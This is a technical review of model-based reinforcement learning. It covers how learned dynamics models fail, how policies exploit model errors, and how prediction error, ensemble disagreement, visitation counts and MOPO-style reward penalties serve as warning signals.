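# Prediction error and visitation counts as warning signals for learned world models in reinforcement learning

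## Learned dynamics models and the states where they fail

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to choose actions. The predictor, called a dynamics model or world model, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward too. It is now nearly always a neural network. Models are useful because trying actions in the real world can wear out a robot or harm a patient, while simulating them takes only computation.

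A learned model is accurate in some states and wrong in others, and a policy trained inside it can come to rely on the states where it is wrong. Researchers look for these states using the model's prediction error, uncertainty estimates that serve as a proxy for that error, and counts of how often each state appears in the data. It is hard to tell whether these signals identify the states that will mislead the policy, largely because researchers define a bad state in different ways.

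### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning treats the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state $s$, which for a simulated walking robot is a list of joint angles and velocities. The agent picks an action $a$ (how hard to drive each joint), receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and lands in a next state $s'$ that the environment draws from a distribution $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return:

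$$\eta[\pi] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \big]$$

The subscripts number the steps. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. The agent has to estimate both from data, as it does the dynamics.

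### Fitting a model and training a policy in it

Learning a dynamics model is ordinary supervised learning on a log of transitions, each recording a state $s$, an action, a reward and the next state $s'$. For example, in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the change from $s$ to $s'$ by minimising the average squared distance between the predicted and actual next states.

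A widely used way of training a policy in such a model is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. It runs as follows:

1. Fit the dynamics model to all the real transitions collected so far.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
3. Draw 400 states at random from the stored real data. From each one, let the policy act inside the model for $k$ steps, and put the imagined transitions in a separate store.
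4. Update the policy some 20 to 40 times on the imagined transitions. The update rule is soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a $Q$-function and shifts the policy towards actions with high $Q$.
5. Go back to step 2. After 1,000 real steps, go back to step 1 and refit the model.

A rollout is a run of imagined steps. Even with one-step rollouts ($k = 1$), the policy gets 400 imagined transitions for every real one, so it needs fewer real steps to learn. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC alone did after 3 million.

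MBPO uses short rollouts because each imagined step starts from the previous predicted state, so errors compound. Janner and colleagues increased the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 on Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, and to 25 on some harder tasks. The Hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse than those trained on shorter ones. Fixing $k$ at 1 kept much of the benefit.

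Theory is less encouraging than these results. For full-length rollouts they proved that the true return $\eta[\pi]$ and the return in the model $\hat\eta[\pi]$ satisfy

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on states that the data-collecting policy visits, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is how far the new policy has moved from the old one. Both $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_\pi$ are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, $\epsilon_m = 0.01$ and the policy has not moved. The bracket then equals 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. The matching bound for short rollouts is best at $k =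 0$, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues acknowledge this and justify using the model with measurements instead, which showed that models trained on more data were also more accurate on the states that slightly different policies visit.

### Model exploitation

A policy exploits its model when it scores well in the model because of the model's errors. Optimisation can cause this without anyone intending it. Suppose a model overestimates the value of some states and underestimates others equally, so that its errors average to zero. Training still moves the policy towards the overestimated states and away from the underestimated ones, so the errors along the final policy's path are mostly overestimates.

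In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent's small controller entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom, in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters (recounted in *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting at all during some rollouts, which did not work in the real game. A cruder failure occurred when the randomness of the model's predictions was set low: the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Policies trained in that model mostly got a perfect score of 2,100 inside it but did worse in the real game than random play, which averages 210. Increasing the randomness made exploits harder to find, but too much made the imagined game too hard to learn from. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber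 say such failures usually occur because the policy visits states away from the training distribution.

Kurutach and colleagues explain that testing the model on held-out data, as in supervised learning, does not help much because held-out transitions come from the same distribution as the training data, while policy optimisation steers towards states where data is scarce. When they trained a policy against a single model of Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell. Training the policy against 5, 10 or 20 models, with a randomly chosen one supplying each imagined step, gave steadily better results, presumably because a policy can't easily exploit a mistake that only one of the models makes.

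Policies don't always exploit errors in a learned model. Janner and colleagues tested for exploitation on Hopper and found that returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would produce overestimates. They attribute the lack of exploitation to their short rollouts.

### Why fixed data makes it worse

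MBPO, as described, can correct its model's errors by collecting new data. If the model overrates a state, the policy goes there, the agent observes the true outcome in the real environment, and the next fit of the model includes it. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never interacts with the environment. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *MOPO* for a penalty on imagined rewards where the model seems unreliable, because no further data will correct its mistakes offline. Without such correction, the policy can train against the same error throughout training.

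Most of the evidence on offline methods comes from a benchmark that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) released under the name *D4RL*. It pairs fixed datasets, typically of a million steps, with simulators in which researchers run the finished policy. The tasks that matter most here are Hopper, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), and each comes with several datasets:

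- "random" holds the behaviour of a randomly initialised policy.
- "medium" comes from a policy whose training stopped partway.
- "medium-replay" holds everything that policy experienced on the way to the medium level.
- "medium-expert" mixes expert behaviour with an equal amount of worse behaviour.

To compare tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale the return:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

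A score of 0 matches the average return of random actions, and 100 matches that of an expert, which on these three tasks is a fully trained SAC agent. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a random return of −280.18 and an expert return of 12,135.0, so a policy that earns 5,000 scores about 42.5. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100.

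Yu and colleagues ran unmodified MBPO on twelve of these datasets. It did surprisingly well compared with SAC without a model, which scored below 4 on every dataset except the random ones. Behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data, is a fairer comparison. MBPO beat cloning on all three medium-replay datasets (47.3 against 38.4 on HalfCheetah). On the medium-expert datasets, it fell far short of cloning on HalfCheetah (9.7 against 35.8) and Hopper (56.0 against 111.9), and roughly matched it on Walker2d.

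That looks like exploitation. A replay buffer contains many mistakes and their consequences, while data from good behaviour alone gives the model little information about what happens when things go wrong. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the scores vary a lot between the six training runs, and a D4RL score measures a policy's return in the simulator, not which states, if any, the model got wrong.

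### Noise, ignorance and ensembles

To flag a state before visiting it, an agent needs a number it can compute without the true next state. The usual choices rely on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) builds into its models. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself, such as a gust of wind or sensor noise, and more data won't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and should vanish as data accumulates.

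For aleatoric uncertainty, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ that both depend on the state and action. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for a single state variable comes (up to constants) to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[\frac{(\mu_n - s'_n)^2}{\sigma_n^2} + \log \sigma_n^2\right]$$

The first term penalizes errors, more heavily when the predicted variance is small. The second term grows with the predicted variance, which keeps the network from reducing the penalty by predicting high variance everywhere. If the network could set $\sigma^2$ freely at one state and action, the best value would be the average squared error observed there. The predicted variance therefore includes both real noise and any systematic error in the mean, and the formula cannot separate them.

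No term in the sum constrains the predicted variance $\sigma^2$ at a state and action with no nearby data. Chua and colleagues note that this variance takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs (those unlike the model's training data), a detail they call under-appreciated.

For epistemic uncertainty they train an ensemble: several copies of the network, each on its own resample of the dataset. Chua and colleagues use five copies and MBPO uses seven. Kurutach and colleagues skip the resampling and vary only the starting weights and the order of the data. Where data is plentiful, the copies should converge on the same mean. Where it is scarce, they have room to differ. Ensemble disagreement is the spread of their means around the ensemble average $\bar\mu$:

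$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert \mu_i(s,a) - \bar\mu(s,a) \rVert^2}$$

where $B$ is the number of copies. The weak point is that the copies share an architecture and draw on the same underlying data. Nothing forces them to differ where they are wrong.

### Three meanings of a bad state

People who talk about a model failing in some state may have any of three things in mind.

Whether a state is far from the data depends on the state and the dataset, and can be determined before any model is trained. Visitation counts measure this most directly.

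Whether a learned model is wrong in a given state depends on the model as well as the data. A network can be correct in states it has no data for if it has learned the right regularity, but if it is too simple, it can be wrong even in states where it has thousands of samples.

Whether a model error harms the policy also depends on the reward and the policy itself. An error is harmful if it makes the policy behave worse or collect less reward. This includes cases where the model underrates a good state and the policy never goes there. A harmless error can become harmful if the reward changes. Yu and colleagues took data from a HalfCheetah learning to run and relabeled it with a reward for jumping. A model that was inaccurate about height might have been good enough for running, but it would be much less useful for learning to jump.

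The five cases below are invented, with numbers chosen to show how these meanings differ. Visits are the number of times the state and action occur in the data, and all other quantities are in the units of one state variable. The last column is the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the true average next state. Only case A has noise in the environment, with a standard deviation of 2.

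| Case | Visits | Predicted standard deviation | Ensemble disagreement | True error of the mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: noisy but well learned | 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B: rarely seen, wrong and harmful | 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C: never seen but correctly predicted | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D: never seen, wrong and harmful, all ensemble members agreeing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 |
| E: wrong only in a quantity that affects no reward | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3 |

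In case A, the model behaves as it should in a noisy state. Its predicted standard deviation matches the noise, and the disagreement of 0.02 is about what sampling error alone would produce (2 divided by the square root of 10,000). An agent that avoided states with high predicted variance would avoid A first, for no good reason. D4RL is unlikely to expose this mistake because, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not explore randomness in the environment in depth.

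B is the case that warning signals are usually designed for, and both its low visit count and its raised disagreement catch it. E has the highest disagreement in the table, which correctly indicates that the model's predictions are wrong, but ignoring it does not hurt the policy. Counts are better at finding harm here. A rule that flags any case with fewer than five visits catches both harmful cases, B and D, with one false alarm, C.

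The false alarm is unavoidable because C and D look identical to an agent before it acts. Both have no visits, a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 and a disagreement of 0.05, so any formula that uses only these values must treat them the same way. The agent can either avoid both states and lose any benefit from C, or accept both and encounter an error of 3 at D. To tell them apart, it needs either a real transition from the state, which an offline agent can't collect, or some outside reason to believe that what held in the visited states also holds in this one.

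## What prediction error measures and when it can be observed

After an agent acts, it observes the true next state $s'$, and the difference between $s'$ and the model's prediction is the most direct evidence it can have of a model mistake. But prediction error is an awkward warning signal because it includes the environment's randomness and the agent can measure it only after acting.

### Splitting the error into noise and mistake

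For one state variable, the squared error is $(s'-\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the predicted next value and $s'$ is the observed one. With several variables, it is the sum over all of them. A model that also outputs a variance $\sigma^2$ can instead be scored by the Gaussian negative log-likelihood it minimises in training, which is $(s'-\mu)^2/\sigma^2 + \log \sigma^2$ up to constants. This score is low when the model gave a high probability density to what happened. If $\sigma^2$ is the same everywhere, the formula is squared error rescaled and shifted, so both scores rank states in the same order.

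Suppose that at some state and action, $s'$ has a true mean $m$ and a variance $v$, which is the environment's own noise. The error then has two parts:

$$s' - \mu = (s' - m) + (m - \mu)$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, $2(s'-m)(m-\mu)$. The cross term averages to zero, because $m-\mu$ stays fixed from sample to sample while the deviations of $s'$ from its own mean cancel out. That leaves

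$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s'-\mu)^2\big] = v + (m-\mu)^2$$

In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) call the second term the excess risk, which is the model's expected loss at an input minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could reach there. They argue that it is a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty, partly because it includes errors caused by a badly chosen model as well as those caused by too little data.

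The agent observes only the total. An expected squared error of 4 could mean a perfect prediction in a noisy state, or a prediction that is off by 2 in a state with no noise. In the invented cases, the expected squared error is 4 at A (all noise) and 0.25 at B (all mistake), so it is 16 times higher in the well-learned state than in the harmful one. Individual transitions are even less informative, since about one in five at A would have a smaller error than B's.

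The agent could solve this by repeatedly visiting exactly the same state and action and measuring the spread of the outcomes, but in continuous environments exact repeats almost never happen. Log-likelihood has the same problem, with the entropy of the true outcome in place of $v$. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that for models that learn their own compressed state, a high loss can mean either a bad model or a good model of random dynamics.

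Whether an error is noise or a mistake also depends on the model. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) lists four causes of prediction error: too little similar data, randomness, a model that is too limited or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best available model. More data reliably helps only with the first. Missing information and difficulty can both look exactly like randomness. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. Predicting where each key ends up is so hard that the error may stay high even though nothing about the keys is inherently random.

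### Dividing by the predicted variance

An obvious repair is to divide the squared error by the variance that the model predicted, which gives a standardised error:

$$z^2 = \frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z^2] = \frac{v + (m-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

If the predicted mean and variance are both right, this normalized error averages 1, however noisy the state is. Values well above 1 show that the model's error was larger than its predicted variance accounts for.

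| Case | Expected squared error | Predicted variance | Expected standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: noisy but well learned | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| B: rarely seen, wrong and harmful | 0.25 | 0.04 | 6.25 |
| C: never seen but correctly predicted | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| D: never seen, wrong and harmful | 9 | 0.01 | 900 |
| E: wrong only in a quantity that affects no reward | 9 | 1 | 9 |

A and B are now in the right order. C and D looked identical before the agent acted but now differ widely. E still scores higher than B, and rescaling by variance won't fix that, because the model is wrong at E.

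Standardising the error works only if the predicted variance is right. Suppose the network had learned from its four visits to B that its predictions there miss by 0.5. To minimise its training loss, it would predict a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.04, and the standardised error would be 1. B would then get the same score as A and raise no alarm, although its prediction would be as wrong as before. The network can also underestimate the variance. If it put A's standard deviation at 0.5 instead of 2, A would score 16 and set off a false alarm.

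*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) traces problems in this kind of training to the log-likelihood loss. They could arise because each data point's gradient on the predicted mean is proportional to $(s'-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Once the network raises $\sigma^2$ at a badly predicted point, that point has less influence on the mean, and the error can persist, mistaken for noise. The paper's remedy is to multiply each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, which restores some of that influence (all of it at $\beta = 1$). This considerably improved both the accuracy of the mean and the likelihood on a range of tasks.

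### The noisy television

The clearest demonstrations of noise corrupting prediction error come from curiosity-driven exploration, where the agent looks for high error instead of avoiding it. In a game where rewards are rare, an agent can go a very long time without any feedback. Curiosity methods therefore add a bonus to the environment's reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{bonus}}$$

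Here $\beta$ is a weight. Schmidhuber's original 1991 version uses the model's prediction error as the bonus. Error tends to be high where the agent has little experience, so the agent goes there and collects data, which improves the model and shrinks the bonus.

Prediction error can work well as a reward bonus for exploration. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with no other reward, and one version scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. But where outcomes are random, the bonus never fades, even if the model is perfect. The standard example is a television showing static, which a curious agent would watch forever.

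In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end, agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time. Adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel slowed their learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) gives a starker example. Each cell of a 30 by 30 grid shows the agent 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell always shows the same pattern, while in the other half the pixels are random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the model of an agent that moved at random had an average error of 2.35 on the predictable half. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent nearly all its time among the random cells, and its model's error on the predictable half was 7.11. Predicting a value halfway between black and white for every pixel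 would give an error of 7.07, so this agent's model had learned essentially nothing about the predictable half.

A cautious agent that avoids case A makes the same mistake in reverse, so the proposed solutions to the noisy-television problem also matter outside exploration.

Schmidhuber's own reply, also from 1991, was to reward **learning progress**, the fall in error after the model trains on a transition. This fall should be small where outcomes are random, because there is nothing to learn. On the grid, learning progress did far better than raw error but still worse than moving at random (2.94 against 2.35). Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result to noise in the estimate, which rests on a single sample. Another likely reason is that training on a random outcome moves the prediction towards that outcome, so the measured error falls a little even when there is nothing to learn.

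Their alternative starts from the model's total improvement on a transition over the whole of training. Writing $e_0, e_1, \ldots, e_T$ for the error on that transition after successive updates, the improvements telescope:

$$(e_0 - e_1) + (e_1 - e_2) + \cdots + (e_{T-1} - e_T) = e_0 - e_T$$

The right bonus is then the current error minus the final error. Nobody knows the final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to predict it from the errors left over after each update. This reduced the model error to 1.86, close to the 1.74 for an agent given the true noise level. Bhaskara and Wang tested the method only on this grid, so how it behaves in a more complicated world is an open question.

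Learning progress can miss states where the model will mislead a policy. If the network is too limited to model a region accurately, its error there never falls and the bonus goes to zero, just as it does for noise. This hardly matters in exploration, and Bhaskara and Wang count it as an advantage because the agent stops wasting time on what its model can't learn. But a policy could still exploit the model in that region.

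Pathak and colleagues train an ensemble of five models and reward the agent for reaching states where their predictions disagree. With plenty of data, the disagreement in a noisy state should disappear even though each model's error stays high. They tested this on handwritten digits, where an image of a 0 always led to another 0 and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s however much data the models saw, while disagreement fell to almost zero for both.

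Convergence takes data, however, and noise can distract the agent in the meantime. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, compared methods on a simulated car in a valley, with and without an extra action that froze the car and returned a random observation. The disagreement agent visited 91% of states without this action and 61% with it. Their own method is a form of learning progress in which a second network estimates the model's earlier error, and its coverage fell from 77% to 67%. This drop was smaller but started from a lower figure, and with five runs per method, the final 6-point gap between the two methods is well within the variation between runs.

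*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) subtracts a multiple of the predicted variance from the squared error to account for noise. Like the standardised error, this method relies on the predicted variance. In Hou and colleagues' car experiment, coverage with this method fell from 33% to 13%.

### When the error is available

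Every form of prediction error contains the next state $s'$, so the agent can compute it only after observing a real outcome. This would be true even if noise could be perfectly separated from the model's mistakes. Ensemble disagreement and predicted variance depend only on the state, the action and the models, so the agent can compute them before observing the outcome.

| Signal | On logged data | On an imagined state and action | One step after acting |
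|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, log-likelihood, standardised error | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learning progress | Yes, after a model update | No | Yes, after a model update |
| Predicted variance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ensemble disagreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visitation count | Yes | Yes, given a way to match similar states | Yes |
| Output of a network trained to predict the error | Yes | Yes | Yes |

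Logged data contains a true next state for every recorded transition. It also contains a true state for each step of a longer rollout, if the rollout starts from a logged state and repeats the logged actions. Once the policy picks a different action, the log has no outcome to compare with the model's prediction.

One step after acting, an agent can compare its latest prediction with what it observes. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to detect that the environment has changed. This comparison doesn't help a policy training in imagination, where there is no observed outcome to compare with the prediction. A researcher can sometimes set a simulator to an imagined state and see the actual outcome, but an agent in the world can't.

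Exploration researchers ran into the same limit. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, 2020) object that a curiosity bonus based on prediction error sends the agent back to states that are no longer new. They use disagreement instead, which lets them train the exploring policy entirely on imagined states. After exploring without rewards, their agent could learn new tasks inside its model and do almost as well as one that had received the task rewards throughout.

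Because disagreement can be computed without $s'$, the agent can also calculate directly how changing its action would change the disagreement. Pathak and colleagues used this method on a real robot arm. The resulting policy interacted with unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a curiosity policy that had to learn by trial and error.

### Why low held-out loss does not fill the gap

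Kurutach and colleagues pointed out that held-out transitions come from the same distribution as the training data. States missing from the data therefore have no weight in the held-out loss, and rare states have very little.

In the invented cases, correcting the model's errors at B, D and E would barely change the average held-out error. Suppose these cases form an entire dataset of 10,014 transitions, and the held-out set has the same proportions. The expected held-out squared error would be 4.003, nearly all of it noise from A. A model that also got B and E exactly right would score 3.994. With a held-out set of about 10,000 transitions, the average varies by about 0.06 by chance, which would hide this improvement. Correcting the error of 3 at D would not change the expected loss.

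Jiang states the condition under which a low average does carry over to a new policy: the data has to cover the states and actions that the policy visits. If $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of the policy's steps at a state and action, and $d^{D}(s,a)$ is their share of the data, then for any non-negative measure of model error

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[\text{error}] \le C\; \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}[\text{error}], \qquad C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

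B makes up 0.04% of the data. If a new policy spends 10% of its steps there, the ratio is about 250, so even a small average error guarantees little. For a policy that visits D, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

A second network can be trained to predict the model's error from the state and action. Lahlou and colleagues train such a network and subtract an estimate of the noise from its prediction. Without that estimate, the prediction is only an upper bound on epistemic uncertainty. Unlike ensemble disagreement, their method can use observed errors to learn about a mistake that all the models in an ensemble share.

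The second network still needs some observed errors to learn to predict them. An agent that keeps exploring can record the dynamics model's error on each new transition before training on it. Lahlou and colleagues rely on this, and they also give the second network an estimate of how densely the data covers each input, to help it with unfamiliar inputs. With a fixed dataset, the second network learns only from errors at states in that dataset, so its output at D, which lies outside the dataset, is an extrapolation, just like the dynamics model's own prediction there. One could withhold a whole region of the data, train the dynamics model without it, and use the model's errors in that region to train the second network. This might well help, but only if errors in the real gaps resemble errors in the artificial one.

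Methods that train a policy in imagination therefore need a substitute for prediction error, and must assume that the substitute is large in the states where the error would be large.

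## Reward penalties based on estimated model error

The most direct way to use an estimate of model error is to subtract it from the imagined reward, so that the policy receives less reward in states where the model seems unreliable. Yu and colleagues derived model-based offline policy optimization (MOPO) from a proof that a large enough penalty makes the imagined return a lower bound on the real one. The proof needs an upper bound on the model's error at every state and action. Nobody has such a bound for a neural network, so the working algorithm subtracts the network's predicted standard deviation, which the proof does not cover.

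### From one wrong step to a wrong return

Let $p$ be the true dynamics and $\hat p$ the learned ones. The derivation starts from what Yu and colleagues call the telescoping lemma, an exact formula for the gap between a policy's return in the model, $\hat\eta[\pi]$, and its real return, $\eta[\pi]$.

Suppose a policy takes its first $j$ steps in the model and then continues in the real environment for good. Let $W_j$ be its expected return. $W_0$ is the real return, and as $j$ grows, $W_j$ approaches the return in the model. The gap is therefore the sum of the changes along the way:

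$$\hat\eta[\pi] - \eta[\pi] = (W_1 - W_0) + (W_2 - W_1) + (W_3 - W_2) + \cdots$$

Each change is easy to work out. $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ have the same states and actions up to step $j$. The only difference is whether the environment or the model supplies the next state. After that, both continue in the real environment and earn the true value $V^\pi$ of wherever they landed. So the change is $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the average, over the states and actions at step $j$, of

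$$G^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat p}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

This is the amount by which the model overrates what comes next. Adding up all the changes gives the lemma:

$$\hat\eta[\pi] - \eta[\pi] = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat p}\big[G^\pi(s_j,a_j)\big]$$

For example, suppose the model is right everywhere except at one state, which the policy always visits exactly once, at step 10. The real next state has value 40, but the model predicts one with value 60. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the model overestimates the return by $0.99^{11} \times 20$, or about 17.9.

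The average is over states that the policy visits in the model, and the agent can generate as many of these as it likes. If it also knew $G^\pi$, it could subtract $\gamma G^\pi$ from each imagined reward, and the policy's return in the model would then equal its real return.

$G^\pi$ is also zero when the model's errors are harmless, as in case E, where the model is wrong only about a quantity that affects no reward. But computing $G^\pi$ requires the true dynamics and the true value function of a policy that is still changing, and an offline agent has neither.

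### Replacing the value gap with a distance

Yu and colleagues replace $G^\pi$ with an upper bound that does not involve $V^\pi$. They first replace $G^\pi$ with its absolute value. Subtracting $\gamma|G^\pi|$ instead of $\gamma G^\pi$ still gives a lower bound on the real return, but it penalises states whose value the model underestimates as well as those whose value it overestimates.

Next they assume something about the shape of the value function: there is a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$ and a number $c$ such that, for every policy, $V^\pi$ equals $c$ times some member of $\mathcal{F}$. Then

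$$|G^\pi(s,a)| \le c\, d_{\mathcal F}(\hat p, p), \qquad d_{\mathcal F}(\hat p, p) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \Big| \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}[f(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[f(s')] \Big|$$

The quantity $d_{\mathcal F}$ is the largest difference, over all functions in the set, between a function's average under the learned dynamics and its average under the true dynamics. It depends only on the dynamics.

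The choice of $\mathcal F$ determines the distance. If $\mathcal F$ contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the distance is total variation and $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Yu and colleagues prefer this version because it requires only that rewards are bounded, which they consider an extremely mild assumption.

Alternatively, $\mathcal F$ can contain the functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states. This gives the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the value changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance between states, the constant $c$ is $L_v$. When the model and the environment are also both deterministic, the 1-Wasserstein distance is the prediction error $\lVert \hat s' - s' \rVert$, so the prediction error is the right thing to penalise. Yu and colleagues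 say that one generally can't verify the assumption about the value. It also looks doubtful for a walking robot, because the value may drop sharply once the robot leans too far to recover.

Both versions lose information about whether a model error is harmful. At E, the distance between the learned and true dynamics is large even though $G^\pi$ is zero. From this point on, the theory penalises model error whether or not it affects the policy's expected return.

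### The penalised reward and its guarantee

The second assumption concerns the uncertainty estimate. Yu and colleagues call $u(s,a)$ an admissible error estimator if it is never too low:

$$d_{\mathcal F}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a),\, p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \le u(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Given such an estimator, they define a penalised reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c$$

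The penalised decision process keeps the learned dynamics and uses $\tilde r$ as its reward. If $\tilde\eta[\pi]$ is the return of $\pi$ in this process, the inequalities above imply $\eta[\pi] \ge \tilde\eta[\pi]$ for every policy, so a policy with a high penalised return has at least that return in the real environment.

A lower bound alone is not worth much, since a bound of minus infinity would also be valid. The main theorem says how good the resulting policy is. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's path in the model, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return. Then

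$$\eta[\hat\pi] \ge \max_\pi \big\{ \eta[\pi] - 2\lambda\, \epsilon_u(\pi) \big\}$$

The proof is short. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$\eta[\hat\pi] \;\ge\; \tilde\eta[\hat\pi] \;\ge\; \tilde\eta[\pi] \;=\; \hat\eta[\pi] - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \;\ge\; \eta[\pi] - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

The first step is the lower bound. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the penalised reward. The last has a factor of 2 because the model can underestimate the true return of $\pi$ by at most $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$.

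The theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with every alternative. The policy that collected the data mostly visits familiar states, so its $\epsilon_u$ should be small and $\hat\pi$ should do about as well or better. How far $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best possible policy depends on the model's uncertainty along that policy's path. If $u$ is zero everywhere, which requires a perfect model and an estimator that assigns it zero error, $\hat\pi$ is optimal.

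Besides the two named assumptions, the theorem requires that training finds the best policy under the penalised reward, which deep reinforcement learning cannot guarantee. It also assumes the reward function is known. If the agent must also learn the reward, $u$ must bound the combined error in the reward and the next state.

### How large the theoretical penalty is

If rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $c$ is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so $\lambda = \gamma c = 99$. A total variation distance of 0.01 at some state and action then gives a penalty of 0.99, which nearly cancels the largest reward the agent could earn there. If the distance is 0.01 at every step, the discounted penalties add up to 99, while the maximum return is 100.

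Total variation has two conventions, which differ by a factor of 2. The first, which Janner and colleagues use for $\epsilon_m$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. The second is the largest difference between the two distributions' expected values of the same function, over all functions bounded between −1 and 1, and it runs from 0 to 2. Yu and colleagues define the distance the second way, but their appendix gives the formula for the first. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda = 99$ is correct on the 0-to-1 scale because all state values lie within a range of 100. If rewards can fall to −1, the range is 200 and $\lambda$ on that scale must be 198.

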